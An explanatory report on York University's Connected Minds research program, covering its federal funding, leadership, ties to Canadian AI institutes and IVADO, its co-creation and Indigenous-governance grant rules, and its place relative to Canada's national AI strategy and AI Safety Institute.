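# Connected Minds at York University and its place in Canada's AI research and policy

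## What is Connected Minds, and where does it sit in Canada's system for funding AI research?

Connected Minds is a university research program on how people and intelligent machines affect one another in society. Its full title is "Connected Minds: Neural and Machine Systems for a Healthy, Just Society". York University in Toronto leads the program, with Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, as its partner. It started in 2023 and runs for seven years. Its main funding is $105.7 million from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund (CFREF), a federal competition that gives universities large seven-year grants for whole research programs. All sums are in Canadian dollars.

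Canada also has a national AI strategy, launched in 2017, that funds research chairs, three AI institutes, computing and help for businesses. Connected Minds is not part of that strategy. Its federal money comes through the agencies that fund university research in all fields, and it won that money in a competition against proposals on oceans, child health and Arctic shipping.

### Aims and research themes

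The program's founders describe present-day society as a "techno-social collective", meaning a society of humans and intelligent artificial agents living closely connected. They expect it to bring large benefits, but also unintended harms that fall hardest on already disadvantaged groups. Connected Minds' *Our Purpose* sets out a three-step plan. Researchers first study how people and machines together produce effects that appear only at the level of a community or a whole society. They then try to predict how new technologies will disrupt society. Finally, they use those predictions to design research and technology with outside partners. The second step is the most ambitious because it requires researchers to forecast social change, not only study change that has already happened.

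The official abstract, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Connected Minds*, divides the research into three themes:

- co-creating research for societal needs and predicted impact, where "co-creating" means that communities and organizations help to design a project from its start;
- the fundamentals of social interaction in neural, algorithmic and social networks;
- designing and developing socially responsible technologies.

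At the launch, York proposed projects that illustrate these themes. One, which fits the second theme, was a study of how the human brain functions when people deal with an AI system and when they deal with each other. Others concerned technologies for healthy aging and a more inclusive "metaverse", or shared virtual world. York also proposed work on Indigenous data sovereignty, the control that Indigenous Peoples have over data about themselves and over their own knowledge. Sean Hillier, a Mi'kmaw scholar of health policy and the program's associate director, told York University (2023) that Indigenous communities lack the capacity to exercise this control online.

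York and Queen's promised to spend the grant on 35 strategic faculty hires, on seed, team and prototyping grants, on events to spread and commercialize results, and on a program of short credentials for 385 trainees and outside stakeholders. Every activity must involve more than one discipline, and priority goes to projects that benefit Indigenous Peoples and other "equity-deserving groups", the official Canadian term for groups that face systemic barriers.

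York contributes law, social science and the arts alongside neuroscience and engineering, and Queen's contributes health research that combines AI and robotics with the study of populations and the brain. According to YFile, York's news site, researchers from eight faculties at York and three at Queen's would take part, along with more than 50 partners, including hospitals, companies, artists and Indigenous communities.

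### Who runs it

Doug Crawford, a York neuroscientist, led the grant proposal and served as the first scientific director from March 2023 to February 2024. Pina D'Agostino, a York scholar of intellectual property and technology law, followed him. Shayna Rosenbaum took over on 1 March 2026, according to Connected Minds' *Where Ideas Meet Practice*. Rosenbaum is a clinical neuropsychologist at York who studies memory and decision-making, and had been a vice-director of the program. None of the three is a computer scientist, which suggests that the program's main focus lies outside computer science.

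Connected Minds' *Leadership Committee* lists two current vice-directors: Laura Levin, a theatre scholar at York, and Gunnar Blohm, a computational neuroscientist at Queen's. Below them, five professors each lead one of the committees for research, training, commercialization, knowledge mobilization (getting results to people who can use them), and equity, diversity and inclusion. Elham Dolatabadi, who works on AI for health care, leads the research committee. Caitlin Mullin is executive director.

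Two outside bodies advise the directors. Judy Illes, the director of Neuroethics Canada, chairs Connected Minds' External Advisory Board, whose members come from fields as different as neurotechnology and music publishing. An Indigenous Advisory Circle advises on all Indigenous engagement, including privacy and data sovereignty.

### What the $318.4 million consists of

York announced Connected Minds as a $318.4 million initiative, the largest research program the university had ever led. About a third of that sum is a federal grant of $105,658,935 from CFREF, of which York receives $82.8 million and Queen's $22.8 million. Spread evenly over seven years, the grant comes to about $15 million a year.

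The makeup of the other $212.7 million or so is less clear. York University said it included "in-kind contributions" and came largely from partners in several sectors, municipal governments and collaborating institutions. An in-kind contribution is something other than money, such as land, staff time or the use of equipment, to which the giver or the recipient assigns a value. Queen's University likewise referred to "institutional and multi-sector contributions", so part of the total comes from institutions and not only from outside donors.

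York's launch release gave amounts for three contributions. The City of Vaughan, north of Toronto, gave land worth $36 million. Baycrest, a Toronto health centre whose Rotman Research Institute studies aging and the brain, was giving $2 million. Mitacs, an organization that funds research internships, gave $1 million for interns and trainees. The land is an in-kind contribution. The Mitacs money is probably cash, since it pays for people, but the form of Baycrest's contribution is unclear. The three total $39 million. York's launch announcements attribute the remaining $174 million or so only to broad classes of contributor, and don't separate cash from in-kind support.

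For most purposes, $105.7 million is the better measure of the program's size, because it is the only large sum that is certainly cash and that the directors can spend on salaries, grants and student support. The $318.4 million is what the partners and institutions had pledged or assigned to the program in 2023, and the largest item York named was a parcel of land.

### How the program won its federal grant

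CFREF is open to any field. It belongs to the three federal granting agencies, which together support research in health, natural sciences and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities. A shared office, the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, runs the competition, and a steering committee at that office makes the final decisions.

The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *2022 Competition* describes a contest in several rounds. Thirty-three institutions sent letters of intent, asking for a total of $3.5 billion. A multidisciplinary panel of Canadian and international experts reviewed the letters, and the steering committee invited 26 institutions to submit full proposals. Outside specialists then judged each proposal's scientific merit and strategic relevance, and the panel assessed it against the fund's selection criteria. A separate selection board considered each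 proposal's relevance to Canada and the quality of its implementation plan. The board interviewed 18 teams by video and recommended winners, and the steering committee approved 11 awards.

One in three of the original applicants won an award. The 11 awards total about $1.38 billion and range from $83.6 million for the University of Victoria to $199.6 million for the University of Toronto. York's was the eighth largest. The fund lists amounts without scores, so York's rank doesn't show how highly the reviewers rated Connected Minds. York had also won in the previous competition, with a vision science program that Crawford directed for seven years.

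Most of the winners had little to do with AI. They included programs on the ocean's role in storing carbon, RNA medicines and the integration of migrants. Two others put AI at their core. Toronto's Acceleration Consortium builds automated laboratories in which AI helps to discover new materials. The Université de Montréal won $124.6 million for R3AI, a program on "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI led by IVADO, a Montréal university consortium. R3AI is the program most like Connected Minds in the federal system, and IVADO (2026) presents the two together as flagship CFREF initiatives.

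The judges were looking for research of international quality that would matter to Canada, not trying to fill a gap in a national plan for AI. Connected Minds persuaded several groups of experts that it met these criteria, in a competition where two-thirds of applicants failed. Its win is not evidence that the federal officials responsible for AI had asked for such a program or had a use for its results.

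### The national AI strategy, a separate channel

Those officials work in the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which oversees the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The government commits money to the strategy, usually in a budget, and the department passes the share for research talent to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. CIFAR is a Toronto charity that supports research across many disciplines and has run the talent side of the strategy from the beginning. It works through three national AI institutes: Amii (the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute) in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

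The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are at the end of the chain. Each chair is a researcher, usually a university professor, who is affiliated with one of the three institutes and receives long-term funding to run a research program and train students. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* gives a recent example. AJung Moon, a McGill engineer and Mila member who studies the safety of AI-powered robots, was among six new appointments. The strategy funds selected individuals and the institutes around them, whereas CFREF gives a university one large grant and lets it do the hiring and run the internal competitions.

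The strategy has grown in four steps. The figures through 2024 come from the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The 2026 total comes from *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026), and the items within that total come from the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

| Commitment | Total | Main items for research and the institutes |
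|---|---|---|
| Budget 2017 | $125 million | AI chairs, the three institutes, CIFAR's national programs |
| Budget 2021 | $443.8 million | $208 million over ten years for CIFAR; up to $60 million for commercial work at the institutes; $40 million for computing |
| 2024 Fall Economic Statement | $174 million | $24 million more for the institutes over three years |
| AI for All, June 2026 | $2.3 billion | Nearly 200 chairs; $130 million for commercialization at the institutes |

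In July 2025, CIFAR and the three institutes privately asked the government for $434 million, including $186 million to extend the chairs program to 2036. They warned that after March 2026 Canada would have no means of recruiting more AI researchers, according to documents released under access-to-information law (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*). The November 2025 budget did not grant the request. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the renewed strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The minister in charge is Evan Solomon, who holds a portfolio for AI and digital innovation (Government of Canada, 2026, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

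AI for All raises the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* puts the starting number at 143, and CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) refers to over 140 appointments. Some of these figures may include everyone ever appointed, and others only the chairs now serving.

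Research is a modest part of the $2.3 billion. The largest items in the strategy include $700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing, $500 million for regional programs that help firms adopt and sell AI, and a $500 million fund to invest in growing technology companies. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body for research on the risks of advanced AI, gets $50 million. The strategy mixes new measures with ones the government had already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026).

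Connected Minds is comparable in size to the strategy's research spending. Its federal grant equals about 85 percent of the strategy's first-phase funding, and it receives $15 million a year, compared with roughly $21 million a year for CIFAR under the 2021 budget. These figures somewhat overstate its size as an AI program, since much of the York and Queen's money supports neuroscience, health, law and the arts.

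### Outside the strategy

The industry department lists the partners in the Pan-Canadian strategy as CIFAR, the three institutes, the Global Innovation Clusters (federally backed industry networks), the Standards Council of Canada and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supplies computing. The list does not include York, Queen's or CFREF. AI for All refers to CIFAR, the institutes and the clusters when describing Canada's strength in AI research and development, but it never mentions Connected Minds, York University or CFREF.

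AI for All also omits IVADO, whose CFREF grant is larger and has AI in its title, so the absence of Connected Minds should not be read as a judgment on York's work. The strategy deals mostly with bodies that the industry department funds or hopes to see grow, and CFREF programs answer to other offices. Several of its commitments concern subjects that Connected Minds works on, such as support for Indigenous-led AI and action against the harms that AI does to disadvantaged groups, but it gives the program no task or money for carrying them out.

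The granting agencies have begun to draw the connection. In September 2026 the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, one of the three agencies, published SSHRC's *Insight on Canadian priorities* (2026), which presents research in its fields as essential to the objectives of AI for All. The council is arguing for the value of research it funds, and the document does not transfer money between the two funding channels.

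Because of this separation, a change of AI minister or AI strategy does not affect the grant that the agencies awarded Connected Minds in 2023, and its directors need not show that they are raising business adoption of AI, the central aim of the new strategy. They answer to CFREF, which assesses each program against that program's own targets in a midterm review. But a CFREF grant has a fixed end, while the chairs and institutes have had their funding renewed or enlarged several times. Connected Minds is in the second half of its seven-year grant, and Rosenbaum's team is already looking for ways to sustain the work after it ends.

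## How does Connected Minds work with CIFAR, Vector, Mila, Amii and IVADO?

Connected Minds works most closely with IVADO, the Montréal consortium whose R3AI program won a CFREF grant in the same competition as Connected Minds. In October 2026 the two opened a joint grant competition. Connected Minds has looser links with the organizations in the national AI strategy. Several of its professors are affiliated with the Vector Institute, and it supported an event that CIFAR co-organized in 2025. There is no public record of a tie between Connected Minds and either Mila or Amii.

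The table below lists the kinds of ties from strongest (left) to weakest (right). Joint funding comes first because both sides commit money and have to agree on how to spend it. Shared researchers are a weaker tie because a professor can belong to two organizations that never work together.

| Organization | Joint funding | Formal agreement | Board seat | Shared people | Shared events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
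| IVADO | RISE seed grants, first awards due March 2027 | The RISE partnership | None | None confirmed | Workshop, November 2025 |
| Vector | None known | None known | A Vector professor, until 2025 or 2026 | At least three professors | None known |
| CIFAR | None known | None known | None | One professor co-directs a CIFAR network | Canada AI Day 2025 |
| Mila | None known | None known | None | None confirmed | None known |
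| Amii | None known | None known | None | None confirmed | None known |

Connected Minds signs formal agreements with research centres elsewhere. Delegations from York and the University of Konstanz in Germany, which has a centre for the study of collective behaviour, visited each other in 2023 and 2024. The two sides then signed agreements to exchange researchers, according to Connected Minds' 2025 impact report. There is no sign of a similar agreement with CIFAR or the three institutes, although Vector, like York, is in Toronto.

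### IVADO

The joint competition is called RISE, which the Connected Minds website spells out as "Responsible Intelligence for Society & Ethics". It offers seed grants, small awards meant to start new collaborations. Every team must include researchers from both networks. Lead applicants from Connected Minds must be members of the program and full-time professors at York or Queen's. IVADO's applicants must hold an academic or research post at one of its five institutions: Université de Montréal, HEC Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal, McGill University or Université Laval.

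IVADO describes two streams. The Neuro-AI stream covers research that links neuroscience and AI, such as algorithms that draw on knowledge of the brain, or systems that learn from human cognition and interact with it. The AI ethics stream covers fairness, transparency, accessibility, bias and AI governance.

The two programs will fund up to three projects, each with up to $125,000 for one year. One place is reserved for each stream. The third is open to either stream, but that project must deal substantially with Indigenous realities, have an Indigenous researcher as leader or co-leader, or both. This matches the priority Connected Minds has given to Indigenous Peoples since its launch.

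RISE has not yet funded any research. Letters of intent were due on 9 November 2026, and the programs plan to invite full applications on 14 December. Applicants then have until 18 February 2027 to submit, and decisions are due on 15 March.

If all three projects receive the maximum, RISE will cost $375,000, or about 0.35 percent of Connected Minds' CFREF award and 0.3 percent of IVADO's. IVADO did not state in its announcement how the two programs will divide the cost. Even if Connected Minds paid the full amount, it would spend only about 2.5 percent of its average annual federal funding on RISE.

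For a single project, though, the grant is generous by the program's standards. Connected Minds' regular seed grants pay up to $75,000 over two years, and its team grants pay up to $1 million over three. A postdoctoral fellow costs $78,500 a year, including a research allowance, at the rates in its impact report. A RISE grant could therefore cover one fellow for a year and leave about $46,500 for everything else. The grant is enough for a pilot study, but a lasting collaboration would need money from another source.

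The two programs had already held a workshop together. CASCON's *Connected Minds × IVADO* (2025) outlines the plan for a half-day session on 13 November 2025 at CASCON, a computing conference. It included two panels of four researchers each, on responsible AI and on how people adopt new technology. The organizers wanted participants to compare approaches and identify "concrete joint use cases". RISE followed eleven months later, so the workshop may have helped prepare for it.

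Individual researchers had also connected with IVADO's universities. Christopher Barrett, a McGill professor and an affiliate member of Connected Minds, contributed expertise and specialized equipment to a York project on brain-machine interfaces. Connected Minds gave the project a seed grant and supported Barrett's part in it with a travel award. RISE funds this kind of exchange and opens it to researchers across both networks.

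### Vector

Vector's ties with Connected Minds consist mostly of people. The Vector Institute lists more than 50 faculty members, many of whom hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and more than 100 faculty affiliates. At least three York professors with roles in Connected Minds are among the affiliates:

- Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari studies fairness in AI, especially in medical imaging. She is a Research Enhanced Hire, meaning that Connected Minds helps to fund her post or her research.
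- Elham Dolatabadi leads the program's research committee.
- James Elder led its facilities and infrastructure committee at the time of the 2025 impact report.

Two other Connected Minds researchers in AI are not on Vector's list. Aijun An holds a York Research Chair in reliable AI that is associated with Connected Minds, and Inès Arous, a Research Enhanced Hire, works on language processing and how people interact with AI.

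At least three Connected Minds scholars have Vector affiliations. Others may too, since Connected Minds had more than 300 scholars by July 2026, according to a release carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026) about its partnership with CIGI, a think tank on international governance.

The shared affiliations are weak evidence that Connected Minds and Vector cooperate, because some of them began outside the program. The Vector Institute's *Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari* lists her as a postdoctoral fellow at Vector and the University of Toronto from 2019 to 2022, before Connected Minds started in 2023. Dolatabadi was a scientist and health lead at Vector before moving to York. According to Connected Minds, she directed seven large projects at Vector with partners including Public Health Ontario and two hospital networks. Her appointment gives the program's research committee a leader who has worked at Vector,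 but it does not commit Vector to anything.

In one case, Connected Minds does fund a Vector researcher. Abeer Badawi, a postdoctoral researcher at both York and Vector, has a Connected Minds scholarship, according to the website of Dolatabadi's lab, *Dr. Elham Dolatabadi*. Badawi studies large language models and their use in mental health. The Vector Institute's *Who we work with* also lists York as a partner university, but that partnership is with the whole university, and most of York's research has nothing to do with Connected Minds.

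#### The seat on the advisory board

Connected Minds' 2025 impact report lists Graham Taylor, an engineering professor at the University of Guelph, on its External Advisory Board. Taylor is a Vector Institute faculty member and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The report gives his title as "Research Director at the Vector Institute", but he held that post only from 2021 to 2023, according to CIFAR's *Graham Taylor*. Vector's interim research director is now Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo.

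In late 2025 Connected Minds still listed Taylor as an adviser, but it gave his Guelph title and didn't mention Vector. At the time, the program was inviting people to apply for seats on the board or nominate others. Taylor therefore probably served as an individual expert rather than as Vector's representative.

By June 2026 he was no longer on the list. Connected Minds listed eight members, including a former Supreme Court judge, Microsoft Canada's national technology officer and an executive from Baycrest, which contributes to the program. None is listed with a post at CIFAR, Vector, Mila, Amii or IVADO.

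The board of directors offers no further connection. All 16 directors in the 2025 impact report were senior administrators at York or Queen's.

### CIFAR

CIFAR co-organized Canada AI Day 2025 with support from Connected Minds. The half-day event took place in Toronto alongside KDD, a major international data mining conference. Connected Minds' account of the event, *Building a More Trustworthy Future for AI*, gives no details of the support, so it may have been money, staff time or publicity.

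The event's main purpose was to present the work of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Four of them gave half-hour talks, which Canada AI Day's *Schedule* summarizes:

- Colin Raffel of the University of Toronto described training a language model only on openly licensed and public-domain text. The model performed competitively with others that had similar training budgets but used unlicensed text. Raffel presented this as evidence against AI companies' claim that they cannot do without copyrighted material.
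- Freda Shi of the University of Waterloo used ideas from linguistics to diagnose and predict the failures of AI models.
- Victor Zhong, also of Waterloo, spoke about systems that let people search complex databases in ordinary language.
- Sivan Sabato of McMaster University explained how to measure unfairness in an automated classifier when a private company will not give researchers direct access to it.

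Ming Hou of the Department of National Defence and Nima Shahbazi of the company Collective[i] gave shorter talks. All six speakers then joined a panel on data, reasoning and trust, which CIFAR's Filippo Sposini moderated.

No speaker on the schedule represented York or Queen's. Connected Minds credits Aijun An with helping to "steer key conversations on openness and human impact". The listed organizers of Canada AI Day are a York professor, probably An, and a CIFAR program manager. If the professor was An, Connected Minds contributed mainly by helping to shape the program, while CIFAR's chairs provided the research.

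Connected Minds described the day as proof of "a strong alignment of values" with CIFAR. The talks only partly support this. Raffel's and Sabato's talks dealt directly with the social questions of copyright and discrimination, but Shi's and Zhong's were mainly technical. One afternoon of cooperation is also limited evidence of a continuing relationship.

CIFAR has a more lasting connection with one Connected Minds researcher, Seyyed-Kalantari. In November 2025 it launched two research networks on AI safety with $700,000 each. Seyyed-Kalantari co-directs the one on dialect bias with Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. Connected Minds helps support Seyyed-Kalantari's position at York and CIFAR funds the network, but there is no sign that the two organizations planned this together.

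CIFAR's chairs program, its largest commitment to individual researchers, has little visible overlap with Connected Minds. Dolatabadi, Elder, An and Arous are not on CIFAR's list of chairs. Parvin Mousavi of Queen's is on the list and is also a Vector faculty member. Her chair connects Queen's with the national strategy, but it isn't evidence of a link with Connected Minds, since many professors at York and Queen's don't belong to Connected Minds.

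### Mila and Amii

The public record shows no agreement, joint project or shared researcher between Connected Minds and Amii. Distance may be part of the reason, since most of Amii's chairs work in Alberta or British Columbia, while a professor at York can hold a Vector affiliation without leaving Toronto.

Connected Minds has no confirmed tie with Mila either, although its partnership with IVADO can give the impression of one. Mila and IVADO both work on AI in Montréal and draw on the same universities. CIFAR lists Mila chairs at all five of IVADO's institutions. Some researchers belong to both, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Christopher Pal, a senior academic member of Mila, became one of IVADO's interim scientific directors in March 2026, as IVADO's *Christopher Pal Appointed Interim Co-Scientific Director* (2026) reports.

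Mila and IVADO are nevertheless separate bodies, so an agreement with IVADO does not commit Mila. Mila receives money through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, while IVADO's R3AI grant comes from CFREF. Mila also has its own scientific director, Hugo Larochelle (BetaKit, *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*).

Nina Wang of York shares a 2026 CIFAR grant with Jean-François Godbout and Taylor Lynn Curtis of Mila, along with researchers elsewhere. They will test, in English and French, how well AI can correct people's factual misconceptions. The subject is close to Connected Minds' interests, but CIFAR's project description does not mention the program.

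RISE could create the first direct link, because a Mila researcher who holds a post at one of IVADO's five institutions could join a team with a Connected Minds professor.

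## How does its social emphasis differ from other Canadian AI research, including AI safety?

Connected Minds differs from other Canadian AI programs more in how it chooses and runs projects than in its topics. Several other bodies also study bias, well-being and responsible design. Connected Minds requires researchers to plan their largest projects with outside partners, can withhold money over a technology's likely social effects, and lets an Indigenous body veto research on Indigenous subjects. It shares an interest in bias with Canada's AI safety program but does little work on controlling highly capable AI systems.

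### From the "techno-social collective" to the grant rules

In *YRC Info Session*, Mullin (2024) gave examples of how technology is creating the "techno-social collective" of people and machines that the program studies. Technology changes how people communicate, introduces artificial agents into their social networks, and opens the way to direct links between brains and machines.

The idea draws attention to effects that appear only in groups. A recommendation system might serve each user well enough and still narrow what a whole town reads and argues about, which a researcher who tested only the system would miss. Mullin also criticized "reactive research", which begins after a technology has spread.

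Connected Minds built this idea into the application for its 2026 seed grants. Applicants must address all three steps of the program's plan, which are understanding, prediction and development. A team that wants to go straight to building a device has to explain why the earlier steps are already well enough understood.

Team Grants, the program's largest research awards, have stricter rules. In its 2024 call, Connected Minds required each team to include experts in neuroscience, technology and society, and at least two outside partners from different sectors. Teams that passed the first round had to hold a co-creation workshop, on which they could spend up to $10,000, before submitting a full proposal.

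Reviewers based 15 percent of the final score on co-creation and plans for sharing results, and another 15 percent on equity and diversity. Together these counted as much as the quality and originality of the research. But a scientifically strong proposal could still win with a poor co-creation score.

Each team also wrote a social impact assessment of up to 2,500 words, covering possible harms, the needs of different groups, environmental effects, public trust and intellectual property. If a project involved developing technology, Connected Minds would withhold funding until reviewers were satisfied with the assessment, even if the proposal ranked highly. Seed grant applicants write the assessment only if they plan to develop new technology.

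Researchers have a reason to take the assessment seriously because they could lose funding. But they assess their own projects, and they do so before the technology exists. Reviewers can catch an obvious harm that a team has ignored, but they are less likely to catch one that nobody expected.

The Indigenous Advisory Circle reviews every proposal that concerns Indigenous Peoples, lands or territories, and can veto any project related to Indigenous research. Its members are Elders, Knowledge Keepers, community members, young people and scholars. Connected Minds also reserved at least 20 percent of the first Team Grant money for Indigenous-led work.

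For some awards, the procedure in Connected Minds' *Connected-EDI* lets staff improve representation by moving applicants from underrepresented groups ahead of higher-ranked applicants. Staff may do this only among fundable applications, and those that reviewers judge "exceptional" keep their rank.

### The guide to co-creation

Michelle Charette, a research associate at Connected Minds, presented the program's co-creation guide at its 2026 retreat. Connected Minds based the guide on a review of 245 peer-reviewed texts. It says that researchers in the program with co-creation experience commented on the drafts, but does not mention any comments from community partners.

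*Understanding the Foundations of Co-Creation* (Charette, Mullin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of co-creation. "Epistemic" co-creation combines different kinds of knowledge to define the problem and what would count as a good result. "Application-oriented" co-creation brings researchers, developers and users together to build and test something. Every project must include the epistemic kind, and projects that turn research into applications must include both.

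Epistemic co-creation can take place between academics from different disciplines, so a purely theoretical project could meet the guide's requirement without involving anyone outside a university. The rules for Team Grants largely prevent this by requiring outside partners.

The guide divides a project into planning, design and evaluation, and provides worksheets. In one worksheet exercise, partners write down each other's views, then each person confirms or corrects what the other has written (Connected Minds, 2026).

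Charette and colleagues also describe seven common risks. One is tokenism, in which partners attend meetings but have no power over decisions. Another is unpaid or uncredited work by partners. A third is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's social effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to change by the time they are clear. To address this, the guide recommends involving partners repeatedly instead of consulting them once.

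Five case studies illustrate the risks, including Sidewalk Toronto, a plan by a Google sister company for a sensor-filled district on the city's waterfront. The company held public forums, but residents had little influence over who would own and govern the data. It withdrew in May 2020. Another case draws on James Wright's fieldwork on care robots in Japan. Engineers treated care as a series of repeatable tasks and overlooked, for example, that care workers used stretching exercises to build trust with residents as well as to keep them mobile.

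The cases show how projects can fail when designers ignore the people affected. They are weaker evidence that co-creation would have saved those projects, because the guide does not compare them with similar projects that used it. Charette and colleagues treat the benefits of co-creation as a hypothesis that each team should test. For instance, a team that says it wants to empower its partners should check whether those partners influenced the work.

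### The five Team Grants

The first Team Grants, awarded in July 2025, are the best place to see what the rules produce. York University's *Connected Minds awards $7.5M in grants to advance technology* describes five projects, each with up to $1.5 million:

- *When People Talk, Listen Completely* develops communication tools, workplace guidelines and training to help people with speech impairments find and keep jobs.
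- *Creative Collectivities* brings theatre companies together with neuroscientists and engineers to study how AI, virtual reality and immersive theatre affect group behaviour.
- A project on epilepsy is building a wearable device that records electrical activity in the brain, so that people can manage the condition at home.
- *The Biskaabiiyaang Indigenous Metaverse* is creating a virtual world for learning Anishinaabe language and culture.
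- *Co-creating Intelligent Neuro-Technologies for Healthy Aging* develops mobility tests and assistive robots with older adults and their caregivers.

Some evidence suggests that partners have affected the work. The epilepsy team says that feedback from Epilepsy South Eastern Ontario influenced the design and testing of its device. In the aging project, older adults, caregivers and clinicians have influenced how the team makes decisions. These accounts come from the program itself and give few details of what changed.

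### Biskaabiiyaang: who controls a virtual world?

*Biskaabiiyaang* is an Anishinaabemowin, or Ojibwe, word for the experience of returning home after a long journey. Maya Chacaby, an Anishinaabe sociologist at York, leads the project with Rebecca Caines, who works in theatre and creative technologies. It grew out of a card-based role-playing game that Chacaby made for online language classes in 2016. Players of the new game enter a ruined world where invaders have killed the language. They restore it by completing quests, learning words and listening to Elders' teachings.

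The Nokiiwin Tribal Council, which represents five First Nations in Northern Ontario, guides the work. York University's *York professor awarded nearly $1M for Indigenous metaverse project* (2024) describes the virtual world as an archive that the community builds and owns. UniVirtual supplies the technology. In *Biskaabiiyaang*, the company says it takes no direct part in collecting or sharing Indigenous knowledge, and turns the material into a virtual world as the council directs.

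The project follows the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession, known as OCAP. First Nations developed them in 1998 in response to research that did not respect their rights or interests, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022). The Centre has looked after the principles since 2010.

If an Elder records a story for the game, *ownership* means the story belongs to the First Nation collectively, as well as to individuals, and not to York or UniVirtual. *Control* means the community decides whether the story becomes part of a quest and whether anyone may use it for another purpose, such as training an AI model. *Access* means the community can get the recording wherever it is stored and decide who else may. *Possession* concerns who physically holds the data. A community that keeps its own copy does not have to rely on a company's promise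 to return it.

Some of the recordings are irreplaceable. Several Elders and Knowledge Keepers who contributed have since died, and the archive preserves their teachings.

The team is studying how immersive cultural experiences affect memory and learning. If this research produces data about First Nations players as well as recordings of Elders, OCAP would cover that data too. These principles may also conflict with university rules. Connected Minds requires researchers to submit papers on new technologies for an intellectual property review, and participants at its 2026 retreat acknowledged that institutional policies do not always fit communities' expectations of control.

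In June 2023, the team publicly released an online game based on teaching cards about sweetgrass. It released a public demo of the virtual world later that year. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation's *Biskaabiiyaang* describes the demo as a campsite and a trail where players learn to move around, find hidden objects and pick up some of the language. No full release appears to have followed.

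Both releases came before the Team Grant, so Connected Minds is expanding an existing project. The project also has nearly $1 million from a separate federal program for research on reconciliation. Chacaby's students reportedly became much more proficient through the earlier card game, but that doesn't show the virtual world teaches the language as well.

### How distinctive is this in Canada?

Social research on AI is common in Canada. SSHRC awarded more than $115 million to AI-related projects from 2020 to 2024, slightly more than the entire federal grant to Connected Minds. SSHRC-funded researchers study job quality, corporate accountability, privacy and many other subjects. Connected Minds is unusual in combining this kind of work with neuroscience and engineering in one program.

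Improving AI is the central task of IVADO's R3AI program, whereas Connected Minds treats it as one route to a healthier society. R3AI's researchers aim to change the fundamentals of AI and apply it to discovering molecules, improving health systems and limiting climate change. The Canada First Research Excellence Fund notes that R3AI, like Connected Minds, prioritizes equity, diversity and inclusion. The two programs therefore share a concern with responsible use, which their joint RISE competition builds on.

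The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto comes even closer to Connected Minds on some questions. The institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes Florea AI, a three-year project that combines computer science, philosophy and psychology. The team wants to design conversational AI that is good for people over time, rather than AI that gives answers they like in the moment. It will also develop ways to measure the psychological effects of chatbots.

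Connected Minds made almost the same subject a priority for its 2026 seed grants, inviting projects on how AI affects attention, judgment and mental health. Florea AI, the Toronto project, is better placed to carry out a large study on this subject because it has US$3.6 million from the Templeton Foundation, while a Connected Minds seed grant pays at most $75,000. Seed grant projects must also work with at least one outside partner, which can be another university.

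The national institutes also have researchers who work on social responsibility. AJung Moon of Mila, for example, adapts safety methods from established industries to AI and robots. According to McGill University, those industries have accepted ways to test an entire system before it goes into use, but AI and robotics mostly lack them. Moon's group develops such methods and turns ethical principles into engineering practice.

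Moon's work could fill a gap in the Connected Minds approach. In a social impact assessment, researchers describe how they will prevent harm, but a description cannot establish that an assistive robot is safe. Engineering tests can help show whether it is. Older people might still not want a robot in their homes even if it passed every safety test, and co-creation should reveal that early. Moon works on policy as well as technical safety, and leads an IVADO-funded project on how AI regulation affects Canadian robotics.

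Connected Minds' strongest claim to distinctness is its Indigenous Advisory Circle's veto over some projects. None of these other AI programs is known to give an Indigenous body similar power over its grants. The Arctic shipping program at Memorial University, also funded by CFREF, goes further, because the Inuit Circumpolar Council co-leads the whole program.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

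The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024, with $50 million over five years from that year's budget. CIFAR runs the part of the research program in which academics propose projects. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, runs projects that follow government priorities.

AI for All lists $50 million for CAISI, a figure that BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* also reports. The amount equals the institute's original budget, so it may be either new money or the earlier commitment counted again.

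CAISI's projects cover more than the dangers of highly capable systems. CIFAR's part of the program supports the two research networks launched in November 2025, one on AI-generated evidence in courts and the other on dialect bias, in which an AI system serves people less well because of the variety of a language they use. CAISI also supports the Alignment Project, a British-led international fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

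At least one Connected Minds researcher, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, therefore has CAISI funding, through the dialect bias network she co-directs. Nina Wang's 2026 CIFAR grant on correcting misconceptions may also be CAISI money, but CIFAR funds AI research from other sources too.

Bias is the clearest overlap between Connected Minds and CAISI. Researchers at Connected Minds also study questions further from CAISI's central purpose, such as whether people with speech impairments can use AI tools at work, who should control Indigenous data, and what rights patients have when a device records their brain activity for months.

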